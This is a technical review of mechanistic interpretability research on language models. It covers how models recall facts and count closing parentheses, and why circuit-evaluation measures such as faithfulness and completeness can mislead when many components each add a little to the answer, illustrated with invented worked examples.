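Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2-XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly.

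Their main tool, attention knockout, stops one token from attending to another over several consecutive layers. If the answer becomes less likely, the blocked route was carrying something the model needed. When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. When it could not attend to the other tokens, which express the relation, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers came earlier. Geva and colleagues propose that recall takes three steps:

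1. In the early layers, MLPs add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token read the subject's last token and extract the attribute that the relation calls for.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position cut that share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

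For the third step, they checked whether any single attention layer's output ranked the final answer first. In GPT-2-XL, this was true for 68.2% of prompts. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so the attention layers were selecting it from many candidates. The model answered the other 31.8% of prompts correctly without any attention layer ranking the answer first. MLP layers account for some of these cases, and in others several components may each have given the answer some support.

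### Four mechanisms that add up to Italy

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that Pythia-2.8b recalls most facts through partial support of this kind. They wrote 106 prompts for ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and measured how much each component adds directly to each logit. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split each head's contribution into a part due to the subject and a part due to the relation. Besides the right answer, they tracked wrong answers associated with the subject, such as "Rome", and wrong answers that fit the relation, such as "Spain".

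Four kinds of component contribute to factual recall. Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, largely regardless of the question. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head promotes "basketball". Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers that fit it, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers that fit the relation, and often promote wrong ones more than the right one.

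Chughtai and colleagues sorted the heads by comparing how much each adds to the correct answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens. A head counts as a subject head if it adds on average more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. The rest are mixed. They acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

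The table uses invented logits to show how such contributions can single out Italy:

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ruins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The subject heads do not distinguish Italy from Rome, the relation heads do not distinguish Italy from Spain, and the MLP layers score Spain above Italy. If these four words were the only candidates, the total would give Italy a probability of 91%, while no single column would give it more than 53%.

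The real model's ranking fits this explanation. On the Colosseum prompt, Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third. One mixed head, number 22 in layer 23, added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.30 from the relation. It also added 0.72 and 0.22, respectively, to the logit of "Rome".

Over all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the correct logit. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and recorded how much the loss rose. They left the effects on later layers intact because later components often compensate for a missing one. The table gives three of the relations:

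| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the correct country. Without the relation heads, the loss is 4.13, which corresponds to less than 2%. These heads separate countries from the rest of the vocabulary, but they don't help distinguish Italy from Spain. The balance between mechanisms varies greatly between relations, so the overall shares don't describe any particular relation.

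The choice of measure can hide whole mechanisms. In the invented example, a researcher who measured only Italy's lead over Spain would conclude that the relation heads do nothing and the MLP layers do harm. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the GPT-2 circuit for "When John and Mary went to the store". The researchers who found it measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", which leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

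### Adding as a procedure

Chughtai and colleagues call a model's method additive if several components independently support the correct answer, differ in which other answers they support, and together favour the correct answer more clearly than each does alone. Their example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "no" is fixed at 1.5, so the network answers "yes" only when both parts add 1. This method is additive, but it is also an algorithm, because the same two checks give the right answer for every number.

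Recall has a similar form. One procedure applies to every fact, adding support for answers that are true of the subject to support for answers that fit the relation. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that this procedure can be enough in a simplified setting, where a one-layer transformer without MLPs recalls every fact in its training data with one subject head and one relation head (a third head handles the other tokens). The procedure can be described in a sentence, but listing what is true of each subject takes much more space.

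Adding the two sets also fails to single out the answer when another candidate belongs to both. For example, a footballer may be born in one country and play in another, and both countries fit "is from the country of". To choose between them, a model has to let the relation influence what it reads from the subject, as in the third step of Geva and colleagues' account. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an understandable way, all of them for countries. But they chose prompts with unambiguous answers, so their data rarely required such a choice.

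The heads' roles are also less distinct in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head attended only to the relation but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, because an earlier head had copied information about the player to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked that copying, the relation head promoted the same sports for every player.

### Looking for the lookup table

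None of this explains how the early layers get from "Colosseum" to "Italy". In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind tried to explain that step neuron by neuron. They limited the study to how Pythia-2.8b recalls which of three sports (baseball, basketball or American football) each of 1,500 athletes plays. They expected each neuron to help store many facts, since a model benefits from storing more facts than it has neurons. The model also has to recognise combinations of tokens, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies Michael Jordan.

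In the simplified circuit, early attention layers gather an athlete's name at its last token, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the sum of the name's token vectors into a vector from which a linear projection can extract the athlete's sport. These five layers alone were 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses, but say that they mostly failed to reverse-engineer how the five layers look up the sport. Each layer made the sport a little clearer, but no single layer did the whole lookup, and it was not concentrated in particular neurons. Cutting the connections between layers broke the result, so the layers were not repeating one another.

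The researchers' best guess is that there is little more to find, because an ideal lookup of facts is pure memorisation. Knowing one athlete's sport barely helps to predict another's, so the network has no shared intermediate step to compute. An arbitrary list of 1,500 athletes' sports can't be compressed much below 2,400 bits or so if the three sports are equally common. In unpublished work, the researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, and found them no easier to interpret.

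Real facts are not entirely arbitrary. If a surname is more common in one sport than in another, a network can use it as a rule of thumb, so some structure may remain to be found. The Google DeepMind team could not rule this out. They recommend treating the early layers as a large table that converts names into vectors, and studying the vectors instead of the neurons that produce them. This gives up on explaining the neurons, which Nikankin and colleagues attempted for arithmetic, where most of the important neurons had a recognisable pattern.

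The table also seems to work in only one direction. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, a problem known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training on such a sentence strengthens the enrichment of A and the heads that extract B from it, neither of which helps the model get from B to A. They describe their evidence as indirect.

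### Several layers and backup paths

Later studies support the idea that facts are spread out. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They searched for a set of layers that the subject has to pass through, where removing any one layer from the set would lose the answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the activations in the layers outside the set with those for "Bill Gates", whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers.

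The average path had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A third of Llama's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search could also use later layers, it found a second path that gave the right answer in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen. The second paths were longer and ended nine or ten layers deeper.

Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use the second paths when nobody intervenes. Where these paths end depends on the method. Llama's ended at layer 17.7 on average when the researchers gave skipped layers an earlier version of the same subject, and at layer 13.9 when they used another person's activations.

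The role of the MLPs may depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token. This revises the first step of the account based on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how much individual heads specialise in it.

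The additive part of the account has held up better. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how four models with public weights recall facts that depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. Information about the year reached the answer through the subject's last token and directly at the final token. For most questions, the models used both routes, and the contributions of the two routes added up.

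### Voting on closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied closing parentheses in code, a task with a short, exact rule. They gave code such as "print(str(231", which needs two closing parentheses, to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A comment above the code gives the number to print. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses in a row, so it has to choose among four tokens.

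They applied the logit lens to every attention head, and to neurons whose output vectors strongly affect the four tokens, to see which token each component promotes. A component counted as reliable on a sub-task if it ranked the right token above the other three at least 70% of the time. Of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, 38 were reliable on one sub-task, three on two, one on three and none on all four. Among its neurons, 626 were reliable on one sub-task and three on two.

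A component that always favours a single closing parenthesis would succeed on every prompt that needs one and fail on the others. Many of the components that succeed on only one sub-task may therefore favour the same token on every prompt. Neurons are also limited because each has a fixed ranking of the tokens, and favours those at one end when its activation is positive and those at the other end when it is negative. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b favours one parenthesis at an average activation of −1.04 and four at 1.29, but whenever it favours four it also favours three.

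Rai and colleagues call components that are reliable across sub-tasks sound mechanisms and the others faulty ones. They argue that errors occur when the faulty mechanisms outweigh the sound ones. In an invented example, three faulty heads each add 1 to the logit for two parentheses on every prompt, and one sound head adds 2 to the logit for whichever token is correct. When two parentheses are correct, that token gets 5 and the model predicts it. When four are correct, the right token gets only 2, so the model predicts two parentheses, which get 3. Doubling the sound head's output raises the right token to 4, and the model answers both prompts correctly.

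The researchers did something similar to the real models, ranking the heads by reliability on training prompts and multiplying the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. GPT-2-XL originally failed every prompt that needed three or four parentheses, but amplifying ten heads raised its accuracy on both to about 100%. Every other model also reached about 100% with at most 60 heads amplified, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Amplifying 20 heads in each of the three largest models roughly preserved or improved their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

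This shows that the models contain the information they need. It is weaker evidence that faulty mechanisms cause the errors, because the main experiments amplified reliable heads instead of removing unreliable ones. Amplification would also reduce errors caused by a sound mechanism that is too weak. The prompts followed one template, so a head could succeed by tracking the length of the code without counting parentheses. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. The gains were smaller in arithmetic. Multiplication accuracy in Pythia-6.9b rose from 14% to 35%, but addition accuracy in GPT-2-XL stayed at 0%.

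### From ten heads to 8,179

Rai and colleagues also looked for circuits by activation patching, with the procedure that Nikankin and colleagues had used for arithmetic. The table gives each model's accuracy and, in brackets, the number of heads in a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 49% (1,264) | 0% |
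| GPT-2 Medium | 100% (15) | 100% (11) | 93% (3,454) | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% (18) | 100% (4,902) | 88% (6,748) | 0% |
| GPT-2-XL | 100% (10) | 100% (8,179) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% (9) | 100% (24) | 100% (50) | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% (31) | 100% (23) | 98% (5) | 87% (152) |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% (6) | 100% (5) | 100% (146) | 83% (157) |

GPT-2-XL is perfect on one and two parentheses, but its circuit for one has 10 heads and its circuit for two has 8,179. The second number exceeds the model's 1,200 heads because each head is counted once for every token position where the circuit uses it. On average, that circuit uses each of its heads at 6.8 or more positions. Both circuits also keep all the MLP layers, so the ten heads alone are not a complete mechanism.

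The largest head counts may partly reflect the comparison prompts. To find a circuit, the researchers swapped in activations from code with one more opening parenthesis, which should make the model predict one more closing parenthesis. In all four GPT-2 models, the hardest sub-task the model can do at all needs more than a thousand heads, and the model gets the next sub-task completely wrong. If it gives nearly the same answer to both prompts, the swap changes little, and the faithfulness formula divides by a very small difference. This doesn't explain every result, since Llama2-7b needs only 50 heads for three parentheses despite failing on four, and GPT-2 Large needs 4,902 for two despite doing well on three. But it makes 8,179 a poor estimate of how many heads GPT-2-XL uses to count.

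A short algorithm exists for this task, and at least one model has come close to it. Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b chose the right token almost every time on all four sub-tasks, better than the whole model's average of 96%. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. CodeLlama-7b is Llama2-7b trained further on code, and the same head in Llama2-7b is reliable only for two and three parentheses. Accuracy on four parentheses rose from 1% to 87% with the extra training, which seems to have extended an existing mechanism.

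Faulty mechanisms could interfere with such a head, much as leftover memorisation interfered with the Fourier algorithm in the grokking networks before cleanup. Rai and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results do not show whether longer training would weaken the unreliable components.

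## Faithfulness and completeness when many parts add up

In the parentheses task, GPT-2-XL's circuit for two closing parentheses was about 800 times as large as its circuit for one, counting each attention head once for every token position where the circuit uses it. Yet both had a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B have an average faithfulness of 0.96. Researchers developed these scores on behaviours that a few heads seemed to explain. When many parts each add a little to the answer, hundreds of different circuits can have the same score, and the same circuit's score can be high or low depending on how the researcher measures it.

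An invented model makes this easy to calculate. It has ten parts, and each adds 1 to the logit of the right answer. The full model therefore gives the right answer a logit of 10, while the runner-up's logit is always 5.5. Ablating a part removes the 1 it adds. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes, depending on what the researcher measures. The first three scores use the standard formula, which subtracts the score of the fully ablated model, and the last does not. The probabilities assume only two possible answers.

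| Parts kept | Accuracy | Logit difference | Probability | Logit difference, nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a six-part circuit, the correct answer beats the runner-up by 6 to 5.5, so the circuit always answers correctly and its faithfulness by accuracy is 1. Its faithfulness by logit difference is 0.6, or 0.11 if calculated by simply dividing the circuit's margin of 0.5 by the full model's margin of 4.5. Accuracy doesn't reflect the four missing parts because it depends only on which answer has the higher logit. On a real dataset, the runner-up's logit varies between prompts, so accuracy would rise gradually with circuit size, but it could still reach 100% long before the circuit contained all the parts.

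There are 210 ways to choose six parts out of ten, and the resulting circuits all score the same. Two of these circuits can share as few as two parts, and two chosen at random usually share three or four. A researcher who stops at 100% accuracy will therefore report one of the 210 circuits, and another researcher may report a different one.

### Minimality and completeness

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and proposed three criteria for a good circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference between the two names when the model runs with only the components in a circuit C, and F(M) is the average for the full model.

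- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M). Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.
- Minimality: every component v in the circuit matters, at least after some set K of other circuit components has gone. That is, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some K, where C \ K means C without K.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model stay alike when the same components disappear from both. That is, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.

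The set K accounts for redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that sub-circuit leaves the circuit empty while the model still works. A circuit that includes both can still be minimal, because each sub-circuit matters once the other is removed.

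If we measure by accuracy, every six-part circuit in the ten-part model is minimal, because removing any part lowers its total to 5, below the 5.5 needed for a correct answer. But none of these circuits is complete. If we remove the same part from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's total is 5 and it answers wrongly, while the model's total is 9 and it answers correctly.

The full set of ten parts also passes the minimality test. Each part can be shown to matter by first removing four of the others, so that its removal takes the model from six parts to five. A circuit can pass this test without being the smallest one that works. The full set is the only circuit in this model that passes all three tests.

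The six-part circuit always stays 4 logits below the model, whichever parts we remove from both, because the four missing parts always add 4. So if the parts simply add up, we learn nothing more from measuring completeness in logits than from measuring faithfulness in logits. A researcher could test whether the parts add up by removing random subsets from both and checking whether the gap stays constant.

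When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads in GPT-2 that copy the name "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over. They then tested completeness by removing the same subset of heads from the circuit and the full model and measuring the gap between their logit differences. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads with the same function. But a greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit can be very incomplete in ways that random sampling did not detect. The worst subsets mixed heads of several kinds, and Wang and colleagues mostly could not make sense of them.

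Nobody could check every subset, even for this circuit. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for one operator have about 10⁹⁶³ subsets, so the only practical option is to search for the worst ones.

"Completeness" has a different meaning in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. The model's MLP design lets only eight neurons per layer act at each token. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Completeness is the probability that remains after the circuit's neurons are set to zero, divided by the full model's probability, so lower is better. This circuit scored 0.2. Circuits for 14 of 15 other prompts reached 95% within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12.

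Every six-part circuit in the ten-part model has a perfect score on this kind of completeness if we measure accuracy, because the four remaining parts give the wrong answer by a margin of 4 to 5.5. Whenever the right answer needs more than half of the parts, any circuit that succeeds leaves too few parts to produce it. A circuit can therefore be complete in this sense and still omit 40% of what the model uses.

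### The choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

1. the size of the units (layers, heads, neurons or learned features)
2. whether to ablate units, connections between them, or whole paths from input to output
3. the replacement value
4. whether to ablate at every token or only at some
5. whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
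6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The last two choices give four different tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ablate the circuit | The model fails |
| Normal | Ablate everything else | The model succeeds |
| Altered | Restore the circuit's normal activations | The model succeeds |
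| Altered | Restore everything else | The model fails |

The second and third tests both measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but they aren't equivalent. Restoring the circuit's activations in an altered run lets the restored signal travel through connections outside the circuit, while ablating everything else in a normal run prevents this. When scored by accuracy, each of the 210 six-part circuits passes all four tests, so even all four together would not single one out.

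The replacement value can change how many parts appear necessary. Suppose each of the ten parts adds 1 on the prompt we are studying but only 0.5 on average over other prompts. If we replace the missing parts with their averages instead of zero, two parts are enough for the right answer, because 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6. There are 45 such pairs, and many of them have no part in common. The logit-based faithfulness of a pair is only 0.2, because the fully ablated model already has 5 of the 10 logits and the pair adds 1 of the remaining 5.

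*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Gao and Gao gave models sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and then a final sentence to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 attention heads look up the labels of similar sentences. No head adds more than about 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. When Gao and Gao changed the final sentence so that the other label became correct, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change and 46 for 80%.

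They then kept only the heads in their proposed circuit, 67 at that stage, and replaced the output of every other head at the last token. They also kept the late MLP layers and left all earlier tokens alone, so the test covers how the model reads the labels but not how it stores them. When the replacement was each head's average over ordinary text, the margin for labels made of rare words fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so by this test the proposed circuit did almost no better than random heads or no heads at all.

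The average over ordinary text was 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than an average over prompts of the same kind. Replacing about a thousand heads with it pushed the model into a state that the late layers never normally receive, so no set of heads could have done well. When Gao and Gao used averages over prompts with the same pair of labels, or activations from one such prompt, the proposed circuit clearly beat random heads. The table shows the margins with activations from another prompt, calculated from the differences that they report:

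| Heads kept | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| About 79 random | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 in the circuit | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 79 heads are the original 67 plus 12 that a head-by-head search added. Gao and Gao say these heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, although the figures in the table are 59% and 49%. The replacement prompt has to match closely. In an early version, it was the same prompt with a different pair of labels, so it preserved the pattern the model was supposed to work out. With that prompt, the 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 on symbol labels, but they actually fall 0.28 short.

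The final circuit has 189 heads, and its margin is more than twice the full model's because many of the late heads it omits push against the answer. Gao and Gao call this circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining late heads does not hurt performance. The circuit is enough to do the task, but it describes the model poorly by the standard of Wang and colleagues, who define faithfulness as closeness to the model. On rare-word labels, it is 1.26 away from the full model, while keeping no heads at all is only 0.95 away.

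The parts in the ten-part model are also more interchangeable than real ones. In the model, we could ablate seven parts and restore the original logit by multiplying the other three by 10/3. Gao and Gao tried this with 20 of the heads that look up labels. Removing 17 of them lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 0.89, and making the other three four times as strong recovered only about half of the loss. Making them eight times as strong made things worse. The 17 heads must carry information that the other three lack, so not every subset of a given size would do equally well.

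### Different circuits for the same task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their method uses gradient descent to learn which of the model's connections (edges) to keep, and sets the others to zero. After finding one circuit for the task with John and Mary, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289. Both scored the correct name higher than the wrong one on 100% of prompts, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to what chance would produce, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. As they found more circuits, up to 20, the number of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges,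 and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of them.

They conclude that a model can carry out one task through many different mechanisms, all present in normal operation. Backup heads, by contrast, matter only after other heads are removed. The experiment is strong evidence that a faithful circuit need not be the only possible one. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses all these circuits at once.

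In one test, the researchers ran only the edges outside the first circuit. These include 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet the model chose the correct name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing. So the second circuit fails when it loses the 96 shared edges and regains the edges outside both circuits. Adding up parts would produce the same pattern. In the ten-part model, two six-part circuits each succeed, and the four parts that each leaves out fail. The overlap can also be much smaller than two in ten. With 100 equal parts and a runner-up at 50.5, two circuits of 51 parts can share as few as two.

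The other reason is that the search is itself a kind of training. It chooses among 32,491 edges by gradient descent, so it could assemble a set that solves the task in a way the intact model does not. This is a particular concern for the three-edge circuit, which runs with nearly all of the model set to zero.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found a result that seems to point the other way. They studied how four models predict whether a person or a thing comes next. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing. Their score was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85%. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, and GPT-2 Small, Llama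 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed between 7% and 13%. The faithfulness of random sets of edges of the same size was at least 85.6 percentage points lower.

When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search with three different samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. They report that the circuits are both necessary and sufficient. But a stable, necessary circuit doesn't have to be unique. Suppose the ten parts differed slightly, with the strongest adding 1.04 and the weakest 0.96. A method that ranks parts by strength would pick the same six every time, and removing those six would make the model fail, even though many other sets of six would have worked. To find the alternatives, a researcher has to steer the search away from the first circuit, as Chen and colleagues did. Punzo and colleagues also searched using prompts with only one sentence pattern, and the circuits transferred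 unevenly to related tasks.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A model that does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics would use different neurons for different sums. But researchers usually score each component by its average effect over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether this procedure can detect when a dataset involves more than one mechanism.

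They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for one circuit with 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model has to remember which object is in which box. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
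|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model seems to do the two tasks differently. But the mixed circuit is as faithful as either specialised circuit, and a reader cannot tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

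Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

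Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Only five pairs involve addition, all in Llama. Three of them transferred in both directions and two in only one. This is mild evidence that addition circuits carry over between formats, which fits Naganna and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B uses many of the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and code.

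Averaging over prompts also understates the importance of narrow heuristics. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the right answer's logit on one prompt in ten, and another adds 0.2 on every prompt. Their average effects are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second neuron ranks higher, although the first has five times the effect on the prompts where it acts. A circuit built from averages may therefore omit many of the heuristics that determine particular answers. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

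Even the wording of a prompt can change the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing whether GPT-2 Small chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. The prompts used different sentence patterns, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Wording had a similar effect in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Models trained to have sparse connections, which researchers had hoped would use one compact circuit per task, did not clearly solve the problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a circuit that covers every way of phrasing a task may be infeasible.

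Some of the variation between runs comes from the search method. Rai and colleagues, Punzo and colleagues and many others use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method converts the altered prompt into the normal one in small steps. At each step, it calculates a gradient, which is how much the score would change per unit change in an edge's activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, and add up the results.

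The difference matters when an activation stops changing partway. Suppose an activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first half of the conversion and then stays there. The score doesn't depend on the activation below 0.9 and rises by 2 per unit above that, so the real effect is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The gradient is 2 for the last 55% of the conversion and 0 before that, so EAP-IG estimates the effect as the average, 1.1. Wu and colleagues' method gives 0.2. To compare the two methods, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. Their method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. Their method reduces the variation between samples but not between wordings.

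### Curves instead of a single score

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, which avoids the arbitrary choice of a single size. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that EAP-IG was the most effective search method on MIB. But a score that combines many sizes depends on the behaviour as well as the method. In the ten-part model, the average logit-based faithfulness over circuits of one to ten parts is 0.55, whatever order we add the parts in. If one part supplied all 10 logits, the average would be 1 for any method that ranked it first. The benchmark can fairly compare two methods on the same task, though their scores will not differ when the parts contribute equally. A low score may mean only that the model spreads the work over many parts.

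Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much a single threshold can hide. He continued training GPT-2 Small in two ways, once normally and once with small disturbances to its inputs designed to cause mistakes. Both versions got more than 99% of prompts right on the task with John and Mary. The table shows how many edges each version's circuit needed to reach a given faithfulness:

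| Faithfulness | Normal training | Training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 85%, the threshold that Punzo and colleagues used, the two circuits look equally large. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so this tie may hide a small difference. At 95%, the normally trained model's circuit is eight times the size of the other and contains about half of the model's edges. Going from 85% to 95% adds 15,000 edges to that circuit, 15 times as many as it takes to reach 85%. We would expect a long tail like this if many small contributions supplement a few large ones.

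A large circuit can also result from a poor search. On single multiple-choice questions about astronomy, Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than choosing edges at random. Circuits found on paraphrases of a question sometimes worked when the circuit found on the original did not. By sampling several candidates and keeping the best, they found circuits that recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average question with 1.3% of the edges. The size of a circuit is therefore only an upper limit on how many parts the model needs to reach the circuit's score.

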